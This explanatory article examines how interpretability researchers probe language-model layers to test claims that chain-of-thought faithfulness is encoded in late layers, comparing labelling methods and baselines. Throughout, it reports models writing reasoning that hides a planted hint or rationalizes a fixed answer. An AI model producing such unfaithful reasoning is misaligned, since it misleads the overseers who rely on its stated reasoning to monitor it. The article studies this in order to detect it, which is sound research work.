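# Claims that language models encode a concept in their late layers, and the evidence needed to support them

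## What it means to say that a concept emerges in late layers

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network as well as what the network outputs. Many of its findings about language models are claims that a model represents some concept, such as sentiment or toxicity, at a certain depth in the network. *Probing and Steering Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness in Language Models*, a paper from a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, is a typical example. It studies faithfulness, which a model's written reasoning has when it reflects the process that led the model to its answer. According to the abstract, the models studied encode faithfulness "to some extent" as "linear directions in middle-to-late layers". The evidence comes from probing, which uses a simple classifier to read the property from the model's internal activity, and from steering, which pushes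 that activity in a chosen direction to see whether behaviour changes.

The shortened version, "faithfulness emerges in late layers", omits both of the finding's hedges and uses "emerges", which has at least two meanings. To judge either version, a reader needs to know how language models and probes work.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Almost all current models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, 16 of them in some small models and several dozen in larger ones. Each layer contains an attention module, which carries information from one token position to another, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector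 at each position on its own. Both add their output to the vector that came in, and neither overwrites it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the rule as follows, leaving out a rescaling step:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell), \qquad h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

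Here $h_0$ holds the vectors for the input tokens and $h_\ell$ holds those after layer $\ell$. Applying the rule repeatedly shows that $h_\ell$ equals $h_0$ plus everything that the modules of layers 1 to $\ell$ have added. This sum is the residual stream. Whatever an early layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer adds something that cancels it. The vectors also have the same number of dimensions at every depth, so a researcher can take the same measurement after each layer.

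After the last layer, $L$, the model multiplies the final vector $h_L$ by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities: $p = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U h_L)$. The residual stream in the last few layers is therefore only a few computations away from the choice of the next token.

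Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain-of-thought, before they give an answer. People who oversee a model would like to read these steps as a record of how it decided. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) includes an example of why this is difficult. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, answered E to a multiple-choice algebra problem. Given a hint that pointed to the correct option, B, it wrote a coherent derivation of B and never mentioned the hint. A reader couldn't tell from the second output that the model had received a hint, which is one reason to look for a trace of it in the activations.

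### From activations to a probe curve

For a yes-or-no property, a linear probe computes a single score from the residual stream at one layer, $s = w \cdot h_\ell + b$. Training chooses the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ that best separate examples with the two labels. The vector $w$ is a direction in the space of activations, and this is what "linear directions" means in the workshop abstract. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the term "probe" in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, for classifiers attached to every layer of an image-recognition network. They compared probes to thermometers placed at many points at once, since a probe measures the network without changing it.

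Researchers often report a probe's success as AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, with ties counting as half. Suppose three faithful texts get scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two unfaithful ones get 0.6 and 0.2. The faithful text scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 0.5 is chance, and a lower value means the probe tends to score negative examples above positive ones. AUROC is useful when one class is much larger than the other. Of the 1,303 human-labelled texts that Angdembay and colleagues analysed, 963 count as faithful, so a classifier that called every text faithful would be right 74% of the time but have an AUROC of 0.5.

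A layer-by-layer probe curve takes six steps to make.

1. Gather examples and label each one, for instance several hundred reasoning texts that annotators have sorted into faithful and unfaithful.
2. Run every example through the model, with the model's weights frozen, and store the residual stream after each layer. A text has many tokens, so this step involves a choice of position. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, used the last token before the reasoning starts, where probes could already predict the final answer with an AUROC above 0.9 on most tasks. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, a study of how models represent moral language, averaged over all tokens instead.
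3. Split the examples into a training set and a test set, and keep near-duplicates, such as two sentences that differ in one word, on the same side of the split.
4. Train a separate probe on the training examples at each layer.
5. Score each probe on the test examples, by accuracy or by AUROC.
6. Plot the scores against the layer number.

The claim that a concept "emerges at layer 20" is an interpretation of this plot, and researchers use different criteria for emergence. Reblitz-Richardson defines the onset as the first layer where accuracy reaches 0.6 and treats the peak as a separate quantity. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025), a study of how models do sums, requires accuracy at or near 100% on the test set. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) use probe scores instead of accuracy, defining a "belief point" as the layer where the average score of the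 positive examples makes its largest single jump. A curve could cross 0.6 at layer 3, climb most steeply at layer 14 and peak at layer 22, and each of those layers could reasonably be called the point where the concept emerges.

The word "late" is just as imprecise. The last third of the layers is a workable default, but *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) defines late layers as the last 40%. In a 32-layer model, late layers start at about layer 22 under the first definition and about layer 20 under the second, so a peak at layer 21 could count as late under the second but not the first. The workshop abstract's phrase "middle-to-late" covers more layers than either definition.

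### Emergence in depth and emergence in training

Researchers can study how a concept emerges in depth by comparing the layers of one finished model, or how it emerges in training by comparing checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at successive points in its training. They use the same probes for both and call both results "emergence", so it is easy to mistake evidence for one for evidence of the other.

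Reblitz-Richardson measured emergence over both training and depth, probing all 16 layers of a small open model, OLMo-2 1B, at 37 checkpoints over its first 36,000 training steps. A probe that distinguished sentences with a morally loaded verb from neutral ones ("She betrayed the woman" against "She greeted the woman") averaged about 95% accuracy across the layers by step 4,000. An average that high leaves little room for differences between layers, so the distinction emerged quickly in training but, by step 4,000, hardly emerged with depth. *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics* (2024) reports a different pattern, in which accuracy rose early in training and then fluctuated, and at any given checkpoint was higher in the middle layers than elsewhere.

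Probe accuracy can also rise with depth in an untrained network. Alain and Bengio probed a small digit-recognition network while its weights were still random, and the probes' error fell from 8% to 2% from the lower to the higher layers, because the random transformations had made the digits easier to separate. Probes can also do better than 0.5 on an untrained language model. In *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026), linear probes for 164 constructs had a median accuracy of 0.653 on the residual stream of an untrained model, compared with 0.998 at the first trained checkpoint. Training therefore accounted for most, but not all, of the accuracy above 0.5.

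A concept cannot emerge in late layers in the sense of being new information about the input. Each layer computes its output from the layer below, so by the data processing inequality its output holds at most as much information about the input as the layer below did. Formally, if $X \to Y \to Z$ then $I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$, where $I$ measures the information that two variables share. Yet in the image network ResNet-50, Alain and Bengio saw probe error fall from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last layer they probed. They attribute this to layers changing the form of the information so that a linear classifier can use it more easily. They illustrate the point by comparing a photograph of a lion with a hexadecimal dump of the same file. The dump holds at least as much information, but a person can quickly recognize the lion only in the photograph.

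In a transformer, the inequality applies to all token positions taken together. The vector at a single position can gain information from other positions through attention. A curve measured at the last token may therefore rise because the model has recoded information that was already at that position, or because attention has just brought the information in.

The steady improvement in ResNet-50 is also a poor guide to what a language model should do. ResNet-50 was trained to output the image classes used as labels, which directly optimized its last layer to separate them. Nobody trains a language model to output a verdict on the faithfulness of its own reasoning, and there is no general reason for such a property to be clearest in the last layer. Palit and colleagues place the belief point for toxicity at layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, and the belief point for truthfulness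 at layer 14. In the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, they place toxicity at layer 14 and truthfulness at layer 1. The depth at which a concept emerges depends on the concept, the model and the method of measurement, so a figure for one model is weak evidence about another.

### The claim as an argument

The claim that a model encodes a property in its late layers rests on five premises. The stronger claim, that the model also relies on what it encodes, requires a sixth.

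1. The labels track the property.
2. A linear probe predicts the labels of examples it was not trained on, and does so better than the relevant baselines.
3. The two classes lie apart in activation space by an amount that matters, given how widely each class is spread.
4. The signal is stronger in late layers than in early ones, by more than noise and a search over layers can explain.
5. The signal belongs to this property and not to something that merely accompanies it.
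6. The model uses the signal in producing its output.

In the workshop abstract, "to some extent" softens the premises about decodability and separation, and "middle-to-late" softens the premise about lateness. Probing gives evidence about whether the concept can be decoded, and steering about whether the model uses it. A good probing score or a successful intervention at one layer does not establish whether the signal is late or specific.

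The claim that late layers encode a concept can hold even if the model does not use that information, or if nobody has tested whether it does. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, explains that researchers train the probe separately, after the model is trained, so a successful probe does not show that the model uses the same information. When Palit and colleagues removed the internal features that fed the toxicity probe in Gemma-2-2B, the average probe score dropped from about 103 to 41, but the model's next token did not change for any prompt. They checked only the next token, so the removal may have affected later ones. Still, a model can evidently carry a readable signal that its immediate output does not depend on, and that signal may be enough for someone who wants a detector. Barez and colleagues consider it proper to use probes to establish that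 information is present, but not to claim that the model uses it.

If the signal is not specific to the concept, the probe only predicts labels. In the study by Angdembay and colleagues, 233 of the 340 texts that humans labelled unfaithful (69%) had a wrong answer. Predicting unfaithfulness only from whether the answer was wrong gave an AUROC of 0.696 on the subset they used to compare detectors. A probe that detected only correctness could therefore look like a moderately good faithfulness probe. It might even be useful as long as wrong answers and unfaithful reasoning remained correlated, but it would not be evidence that the model represents faithfulness.

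The premise about specificity can hold even if the one about lateness fails. The claim would then be only that the model encodes the property linearly somewhere. That is nearly as useful for deciding whether the model represents faithfulness at all, but it doesn't justify saying that the concept "emerges" in late layers. The distinction matters because searching over layers is routine. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), for example, steers at the layer whose probe has the highest test AUROC. That is a sensible way to choose where to intervene, but the highest of several dozen noisy numbers is partly luck, so its position is weak evidence that late layers differ from early ones.

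A concept can be decodable without being well separated, because a probe can classify perfectly even when the gap between the classes is narrow. In *Calibrated concept profiles*, median probe accuracy stayed at 0.998 or 0.999 across the trained checkpoints, while the median margin, which measures how far examples fall from the probe's boundary, rose from 13.8 to 16.5 and fell back to 14.8. Accuracy was too close to its maximum to reflect the change. If the classes turn out to lie only slightly apart, the evidence supports the claim that a probe can tell them apart on data like the test data, but not the much stronger claim that the model's late layers sort reasoning into faithful and unfaithful.

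If a concept cannot be linearly decoded, there is no basis for claiming that a particular layer encodes it linearly. However, a failed probe does not prove that the property is absent, because the information may be at another token position or in a form that no linear classifier can read. Barez and colleagues list inferring absence from low probe accuracy among the misuses of probing.

Bad labels can lead a probe to learn the wrong concept even when every measurement looks good. Suppose annotators tend to mark clumsy reasoning as unfaithful. The probe then learns to detect clumsiness, the classes separate by clumsiness, and the curve shows the depth at which clumsiness becomes readable. The late layers do encode something, and the model may even use it, but it is wrong to call it unfaithfulness. Testing on more data labeled by the same annotators would not reveal the mistake.

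## What counts as faithful reasoning, and how the labels are made

A model's written reasoning is faithful if it reflects the computation that produces the model's answer. In *FaithCoT-Bench*, a collection of reasoning texts with human labels, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) define the labelling task as a function $f(q, C) \mapsto \{0, 1\}$. It takes a question $q$ and a written chain of reasoning $C$, and returns 1 if $C$ fails to reflect the model's internal reasoning, $R$. They also point out that nobody can observe $R$. Every labelling method therefore uses something observable in its place, and a probe trained on the labels learns about that substitute.

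Correctness is one of several properties of reasoning that are easier to observe than faithfulness and easy to mistake for it. If a model miscalculates a product, writes down the wrong result and bases its answer on it, its reasoning is faithful even though its answer is wrong. FaithCoT-Bench instructs its annotators to count such reasoning as faithful "even if some steps contain factual or logical errors". Shen and colleagues reported that the annotators considered the reasoning faithful for 189 of 393 wrong answers and unfaithful for 185 of 790 right answers.

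Plausibility is how convincing the text is to a reader. In *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) compared plausibility with the text's influence on a model's answer. They adjusted the model's weights to make one of its reasoning steps less likely, then checked whether its answer changed. The steps this method identified as important did not seem plausible to people in a human study.

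Consistency means that the steps follow from one another and support the answer. A reader can check this without knowing anything about the model. Verbalization means that the text mentions some known influence, usually a hint that researchers planted in the prompt. The text can mention a hint that didn't affect the answer, or omit a hint but still describe most of the computation.

### Observational and interventional definitions

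Consistency and faithfulness are hard to separate in ordinary language, so Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, trained small transformers on a task where they could define both exactly. Each example is a chain of arithmetic modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around after 96:

$$2 \times 9 - 19 \;\to\; 18 - 19 \;\to\; 96$$

The prompt is $e_1$, the reasoning step is $e_2$ and the solution is $e_3$. The correct rule $f_1$ turns $e_1$ into $e_2$, the correct rule $f_2$ turns $e_2$ into $e_3$, and $f$ applies $f_1$ and then $f_2$.

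Under the observational definition, a model reasons faithfully if the step and the solution it writes match the correct ones for every prompt. Researchers can apply this definition using only the model's output. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot distinguish genuine step-by-step reasoning from an explanation added afterward, since both can produce a correct chain. The definition also requires correctness, so a model that makes a multiplication error and then relies on its own wrong product counts as unfaithful.

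The interventional definition asks what happens to the solution when a researcher replaces the step. Write $\hat f_2(e_1, e_2)$ for the solution that the model gives after prompt $e_1$ and step $e_2$, whether or not the two agree. Wang and colleagues define two extremes:

- Stepwise reasoning: $\hat f_2(e_1, e_2) = f_2(e_2)$ for all $e_1$ and $e_2$, so the solution depends only on the written step.
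- Skip-step reasoning: $\hat f_2(e_1, e_2) = f(e_1)$ for all $e_1$ and $e_2$, so the solution depends only on the prompt.

Suppose a researcher changes 18 to 30 in the example. A stepwise model now answers $30 - 19 = 11$, while a skip-step model still answers 96. The stepwise condition tests only whether the model uses what it writes. For perfect faithfulness, Wang and colleagues also require the model to write the correct step in the first place.

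Either pattern can arise from ordinary training. Wang and colleagues randomly corrupted some of the numbers in the training chains. When they corrupted few reasoning steps, the models reasoned stepwise, but beyond a critical level of noise, replacing the step barely changed the solution. Both rules fit the correct chains, but a model trained only on those chains learned the stepwise rule. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a bias toward simpler rules, since working from the step takes one operation and working from the prompt takes two.

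Natural language has no $f_2$ that specifies which answer should follow from an altered step, so researchers who apply interventions to real reasoning usually run the weaker test of whether the answer changes at all.

### Two runs with the same text

Suppose a model answers the same algebra problem twice. In the first run, the prompt contains only the question, and the model writes five steps and uses them to reach the answer B. In the second run, the prompt also contains the sentence "I think the answer is B". The model takes its answer from that sentence but happens to write the same five steps, word for word.

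The two texts are equally correct, plausible and consistent, and neither mentions a hint, but the model used its text only in the first run. If a researcher changed a number in the third step, the first run's answer would change and the second run's would still be B. Someone who reads only the question and the steps has to give both texts the same label, so one label will be wrong.

A probe can face the same limit. A transformer's activations depend only on its weights and the tokens it receives. Suppose a hinted run and an unhinted run produce the same text, and a researcher deletes the hint before feeding each text back through the model to store its activations. The activations are then identical at every layer, so every probe gives both runs the same score. Two long texts will rarely match word for word. But even when they differ, once the hint is deleted, a probe can distinguish hinted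 runs from unhinted ones only by using information in the question or the written reasoning.

### Four sources of labels

FaithCoT-Bench uses human labels. Shen and colleagues gave four models 378 questions on logic, common misconceptions, algebra and biomedicine. Two experts labelled every response independently, discussed those they disagreed on or felt unsure about, and discarded any they couldn't settle. Their final agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.81 and 0.97 in each domain (kappa measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1). But they reached this agreement after discussion, and it shows only that they applied the same criteria.

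Those criteria are visible signs in the text. The most common were skipping a step (24% of cases) and elaborating on the chosen answer while neglecting the alternatives (20%). Shen and colleagues define post-hoc reasoning as steps that a model constructs to justify a predetermined answer, but annotators cannot observe that process. A human label therefore marks text that looks to an expert like rationalization or a broken argument, and Shen and colleagues leave open whether these signs match the model's decision process. In their comparison of automatic detectors, language models that judged the text did best, as one would expect if the labels reflect visible features.

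Hint-induced flips let researchers label faithfulness by experiment instead of relying on an annotator. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reproduced the usual experiment on three small models. They asked a question, asked it again with a hint towards a different answer, and kept the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. In this method, a chain of thought counts as unfaithful if it doesn't mention the hint. At least 80% of the chains of thought met this criterion for every combination of model, dataset and hint they tried.

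Zaman and Srivastava argue that many of these texts are incomplete, not unfaithful. They replaced the whole reasoning text with three dots, and in many settings this changed the answer for more than 20% of the supposedly unfaithful texts, so the model had been relying on them. They also measured how much of the hint's influence passes through the text:

$$\mathrm{NIE} = \mathbb{E}\,[\,p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)\,]$$

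Here $p_h$ is the probability of the hinted answer, $x$ is the question without the hint, and $c$ and $c_h$ are the reasoning the model wrote without and with the hint. If $c_h$ raises the probability of the hinted answer when the hint is absent, the reasoning carries some of the hint's influence. When the hint was attributed to "a Stanford professor", this indirect effect was reliably different from zero for all three models on all three datasets.

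This is good evidence that an unmentioned hint doesn't always mean the model ignored the text. But it doesn't show that the texts are faithful. A hint can push a model to write a tidy argument for B, which then leads the model to answer B. The model has used the text, but a reader can't learn from it why the argument favoured B. The flip label detects that omission, and the indirect effect measures use of the text. The omission matters more to someone monitoring a model for hidden influences.

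The label also depends on how researchers detect a mention. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, planted six kinds of hint in questions to 12 open-weight reasoning models and found 10,276 cases in which the hint changed the answer. Models acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of those cases, depending on the model. A keyword count found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the models' thinking text but only 28.6% of their answer text, so the label can change with which part of the output a researcher checks. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) applied three automatic classifiers to the same 10,276 cases. Overall faithfulness rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points between classifiers, rates for a single type of hint differed by up to 43.4 points, and some models changed places in the ranking. Zaman and Srivastava used a language model as a judge. It agreed with their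 manual annotations 80% of the time, but only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. Their findings held when they kept only texts that contained none of the hint's words.

Researchers can find inconsistency without planting a hint. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models pairs of opposite questions, such as whether a river in India lies south of a salt flat in Argentina and whether the salt flat lies south of the river. Some models argued fluently for "no" both times. Arcuschin and colleagues call the property they measured behavioural faithfulness, and consider it necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness to the internal computation. They label each pair of questions using many sampled answers, so the label doesn't show which individual text is unfaithful. Unfaithful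 pairs can also be too rare to train a probe. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking had 2 out of 4,834.

Researchers can generate as many examples as they want by instructing a model to rationalize. Angdembay and colleagues asked models to solve mathematics problems step by step and labeled the correct solutions genuine reasoning. For the post-hoc class, they gave the model the correct answer and told it to write convincing reasoning that leads to that answer. The labels record which instruction the model received. A model given the answer may still work through the problem, and a model that rationalizes unprompted may do so differently from one told to.

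The last approach changes or removes steps in the reasoning. In one test from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), researchers cut the reasoning off after each sentence and ask the model for its answer. If the answer already matches the one given after the full reasoning, the later sentences were probably post-hoc, written after the model had settled on its answer. According to the paper, post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful, and reasoning that isn't post-hoc can be unfaithful.

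FaithCoT-Bench includes a related score, which averages the change in the answer's probability over the removal of each of $T$ steps:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \left| P(a^* \mid C) - P(a^* \mid C \setminus \mathrm{step}_i) \right|$$

Suppose a model gives its answer $a^*$ a probability of 0.9 after a three-step text, and removing each step in turn gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. The score is the average drop, $(0 + 0.1 + 0.4)/3$, or about 0.17. A high score is supposed to mean that the answer depends on the steps.

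Tutek and colleagues object that deleting a step from the text does not delete the knowledge from the model, which may reconstruct the missing step, so they think such tests measure whether the model is consistent with its own text. They instead weaken the step in the model's weights. If the answer changes, they can call the step faithful with some confidence. If it doesn't, the reasoning may be unfaithful, but the procedure may also have missed the real reasoning, or the model may have had a second valid route to the answer. A probe needs both faithful and unfaithful examples, and this method is a better source of faithful ones.

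### Human labels on right and wrong answers

In *Two Regimes*, Angdembay and colleagues used probes to compare three of these labelling methods and tested the step-removal score against human labels. They used the public release of FaithCoT-Bench, which labels 1,304 texts as faithful or unfaithful and also gives 1,303 of them a code that combines faithfulness with whether the answer was right.

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
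|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 281 | 233 |
| Right answer | 682 | 107 |

The concentration of unfaithful texts on wrong answers depends on which labels are used: it is 69% here but was 52% in the earlier set that Shen and colleagues analysed. The release's documentation also had the codes for right and wrong answers reversed until the maintainers corrected it in July 2026, so a researcher who relied on it before then would have unknowingly swapped the two rows.

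Angdembay and colleagues found that none of the automatic metrics they tested beat a crude predictor that calls every wrong answer unfaithful, which had an AUROC of 0.696. GPT-4o-mini, acting as judge without seeing the correct answers, did better on the full set of labels (0.782 against 0.703).

Separating the texts by correctness removes that shortcut. Among right answers, the best metrics scored between 0.63 and 0.67 and the judge scored 0.830. Among wrong answers, no metric was detectably better than chance and the judge scored 0.679.

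The concentration may partly arise because annotators could plausibly see whether an answer was right. Angdembay and colleagues reply that the pattern holds when they use the plain faithful-or-unfaithful label instead of the combined code. But both labels come from the same annotation and agree in 95.7% of cases, so this is weak evidence against this explanation. Their hint-induced flips are better evidence, because every text in both classes ends at a right answer and a probe can still tell the classes apart.

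The step-removal score, used as intended, had an AUROC of 0.349 against the human labels, so it tended to rate unfaithful texts as more faithful than faithful ones. Among texts with right answers, the AUROC was 0.333, and the average score was 0.230 for faithful texts and 0.405 for unfaithful ones. Among texts with wrong answers, the AUROC was 0.470, close to chance. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that can solve the problem recovers the answer when a step is removed, whereas a rationalization built around a fixed answer no longer leads to that answer.

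They conclude that the score measures how tightly the answer depends on the text, and that it shouldn't serve as ground truth for faithfulness. The conclusion is sound if the annotators' labels are the standard. Under the interventional definition, however, an answer that doesn't depend on the written steps is a sign of skip-step reasoning, so the annotators could be wrong about some of these texts. Deleting a step can't show whether the model used it, because a model that fills the gap may still have used the step when it was there. Replacing the step with a wrong one, as Wang and colleagues do, is a better test of use. A probe trained on step-removal scores and one trained on human labels could point in opposite directions, even if each is accurate on its own labels.

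### Probes trained on different labels

Angdembay and colleagues trained probes on two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, to distinguish faithful from unfaithful texts. On wrong answers, Llama's probe reached a significant held-out AUROC of 0.67 ± 0.08, with the layer chosen within the training data, while Qwen's score of 0.55 was not significant. On right answers, Qwen's probe reached a significant 0.701. Llama's best-layer score was higher, at 0.759, but it came from only 26 unfaithful texts and was not significant after correcting for the search over layers. The samples are too small to say whether the models really differ.

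A text baseline, which trains a classifier on the output of a separate, smaller language model, scored below 0.5 on the wrong answers. This suggests that Llama's activations make accessible some information that a simple reading of the text misses. That information must be present in the text, because Angdembay and colleagues obtained the activations by feeding finished texts back through the model. They concede that a stronger text model might narrow the gap.

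The hint-induced flips show why such baselines matter. Angdembay and colleagues took problems that a model had got wrong, added a hint towards the right answer, and kept the cases where the model switched to that answer without mentioning the hint. For Llama this gave 185 flips and 428 genuine solutions. The probe scored 0.752 for Llama and 0.835 for Qwen. But a probe given only the question scored 0.646 and 0.664, and the text baseline scored 0.611 and 0.751. All the flips came from problems the model had failed and all the genuine solutions from problems it had solved, so the probe's score probably reflects problem difficulty in part. With the reasoning included, the probe scored about 0.11 above the better baseline for Llama and 0.08 above it for Qwen.

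The flips are also noisy, because the models sampled their answers at random. Llama solved 59% of the flipped problems on a second attempt without the hint, so for many of these texts the hint may not have caused the change. When Angdembay and colleagues kept only the 47 of Llama's 185 flips where the model failed two further attempts, Llama's cross-validated score rose to 0.818, as we would expect if cleaner labels help.

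A probe's good score on constructed examples would matter more if the probe also worked on the human labels. The table gives the AUROC of probes trained on one kind of label and tested on the human labels, averaged over all layers to avoid inflating the score by picking the best layer.

| Labels used for training | Llama, wrong answers | Llama, right answers | Qwen, wrong answers | Qwen, right answers |
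|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hint-induced flips (mathematics) | 0.616 | 0.555 | 0.484 | 0.425 |
| Instructed rationalization | 0.431 | 0.557 | not reported | 0.517 |
| Human labels on the other kind of answer | 0.529 | 0.522 | 0.546 | 0.574 |

Only the 0.616 is significant ($p = 0.017$). Instructed rationalization was the most convenient set to build. Probes trained on it beat chance on instructed examples in all seven models that Angdembay and colleagues tried, but they did not transfer to either group of human labels. Training and testing a detector on instructed examples alone would not have revealed this failure.

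The successful transfer is odd because the flips all end at right answers, yet they resemble human-labelled unfaithfulness on wrong answers. Question difficulty probably does not explain this, since the question-only probe did not transfer (0.413). Angdembay and colleagues propose that in both cases the written reasoning did not produce the answer the model would have reached on its own, but for the human-labelled texts this is a guess. When the flips came from logic questions instead of mathematics, Llama's probes stopped transferring and Qwen's began to (0.553 on wrong answers), though this test was exploratory and not corrected for multiple comparisons. The link between flips and human labels is therefore modest and appears only in some combinations of model and source, and there is no evidence yet of a single direction for unfaithfulness.

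### One model, three peak layers

The choice of label also changes the apparent depth. Angdembay and colleagues plotted probe AUROC by layer for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, and the peak moved with the labels:

| Labels | Peak layer |
|---|---|
| Instructed rationalization | 9 |
| Hint-induced flips | 17 |
| Human annotation, wrong answers | 29 |

The model, the token position and the type of probe were the same each time. A paper using only instructed examples would report an early signal, while one using only human labels would report that unfaithfulness emerges in late layers.

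The table does not show that three kinds of unfaithfulness sit at three different depths. Angdembay and colleagues call the curves descriptive and warn that the peaks may move under resampling. The human-labelled peak comes from 144 texts, so a few differently labelled examples could shift the best layer. The sets also differ in subject matter, since the instructed set is all mathematics while the human-labelled set includes logic, trivia and biomedicine. Still, the failed transfers give some reason to think that the labels pick out different things. At the least, a late peak under one label is no evidence of a late peak under another.

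These peaks are limited evidence of how the model reasoned. Angdembay and colleagues stored the activations at the final token, after the model had read the whole text and its answer, and they left the hint out of the input. A peak at layer 29 therefore describes how Llama represents a finished text that includes the answer. The activations may have been different when the model chose its answer, especially with a hint in the input. To study that choice, researchers would have to store activations while the model writes, at the positions where it chooses its answer.

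## Linear decodability and what a probe's accuracy shows

A property is linearly decodable at a layer if a linear probe trained on that layer's activations predicts the labels of new examples better than the relevant baselines. The choice of baseline matters as much as the score, as the question-only probe on the hint-induced flips showed. A result applies only to the layer, token position and kind of data tested.

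Saying that a label is linearly decodable from the activations is a stronger claim than saying that the activations contain the information. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, $u$ and $v$, each equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the label is positive when they have the same sign. The two coordinates together determine the label. But a linear score $w_1u + w_2v$ takes the values $\pm(w_1+w_2)$ on the positive examples and $\pm(w_1-w_2)$ on the negative ones, so its AUROC is 0.5 whatever the weights. If a later layer computes the product $uv$ and writes it into a third coordinate, a linear probe can classify every example correctly from that coordinate alone.

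Some linearly decodable labels are easier to extract than others. A probe may reach the same final accuracy on two labels but need fifty examples to learn one and fifty thousand to learn the other.

The claim that a model represents a property as a feature is stronger than the claim that a probe can decode it. It means that the model's activations move along a particular direction when the property changes. A probe's weights may not point in that direction. If one coordinate holds a signal plus noise and another holds only the same noise, the best probe subtracts the second from the first, although the classes differ only in the first. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, looked for this effect in 150 probes on two open models. They compared each probe's weights with its activation pattern, the direction in which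 activations vary along with the probe's score. The median cosine similarity was 0.30 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 for Qwen 2.5 7B, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The patterns almost coincided with the difference between the class means (0.99). A probe can therefore predict a label well even when its weights point far from the direction in which the classes differ.

### What can grow with depth

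The data processing inequality implies that the vectors at all token positions, taken together, cannot gain information about a label from one layer to the next. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) applied this to BERT, a language model from 2018. They assumed that BERT never gives two different sentences the same vectors. If so, its vectors hold exactly as much information about any label as the sentence itself. They wrote that probing, viewed this way, "may not be a well grounded enterprise at all", and that the field needs a formal definition of ease of extraction.

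A single position can still gain information. In one example, "love" is the subject of "love is blind" and the object of "greed can blind love". The word's embedding, which is its vector before the first layer, doesn't reveal which role it has, so attention has to bring in information from the other words.

*What are They Thinking?* (Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a probe's accuracy can depend on which tokens it reads. The experiment used 11,854 generated short texts, half of which expressed ambition ("I aim to reach a million followers this year") and half of which had the same structure without it. In Llama-3-8B, a probe on the layer-0 embedding of the last token was right about 50% of the time. A probe on the average of all the layer-0 embeddings was right 87% of the time, before any attention module or MLP had run. The full-size probe on the last token reached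 81% at layer 1 and 92% at layer 32. Most of that rise could come from attention gathering words that already gave the label away, so the rise alone doesn't show that the model works out ambition in its layers.

Averaging over tokens can obscure a concept that appears only briefly. When Abdelwahab and colleagues wrote 32-sentence stories in which only two sentences expressed ambition, the last-token probe's output rose and fell with those sentences, while the running-average probe's output did not track them. A chain-of-thought can be just as long, so an averaged layer-0 baseline may be weak there. But the baseline takes almost no compute, and a late-layer probe that can't beat it provides very little evidence for a claim about late layers.

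### Usable information

What can emerge with depth, then, is accessibility. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, made this precise by limiting what the observer can compute. They start with a predictive family $\mathcal{V}$, the set of predictors available to the observer, which must include predictors that ignore the input. The uncertainty about a label $Y$ that remains after seeing $X$ is the lowest average loss that any member of the family can achieve, and $\mathcal{V}$-information is the drop in that loss:

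$$H_\mathcal{V}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[x](y)\right], \qquad I_\mathcal{V}(X \to Y) = H_\mathcal{V}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_\mathcal{V}(Y \mid X)$$

The symbol $\varnothing$ stands for no input. Of the 1,303 human-labelled texts in the previous section, 963 are faithful, so a predictor without access to the activations has a loss of at least 0.83 bits per text. If the best linear probe reduced the loss to 0.65 bits, the activations would hold 0.18 bits of linearly usable information. In the example with $u$ and $v$, the best logistic regression gives both coordinates zero weight, so the usable information is zero. Once a layer has written out $uv$, the usable information is one bit.

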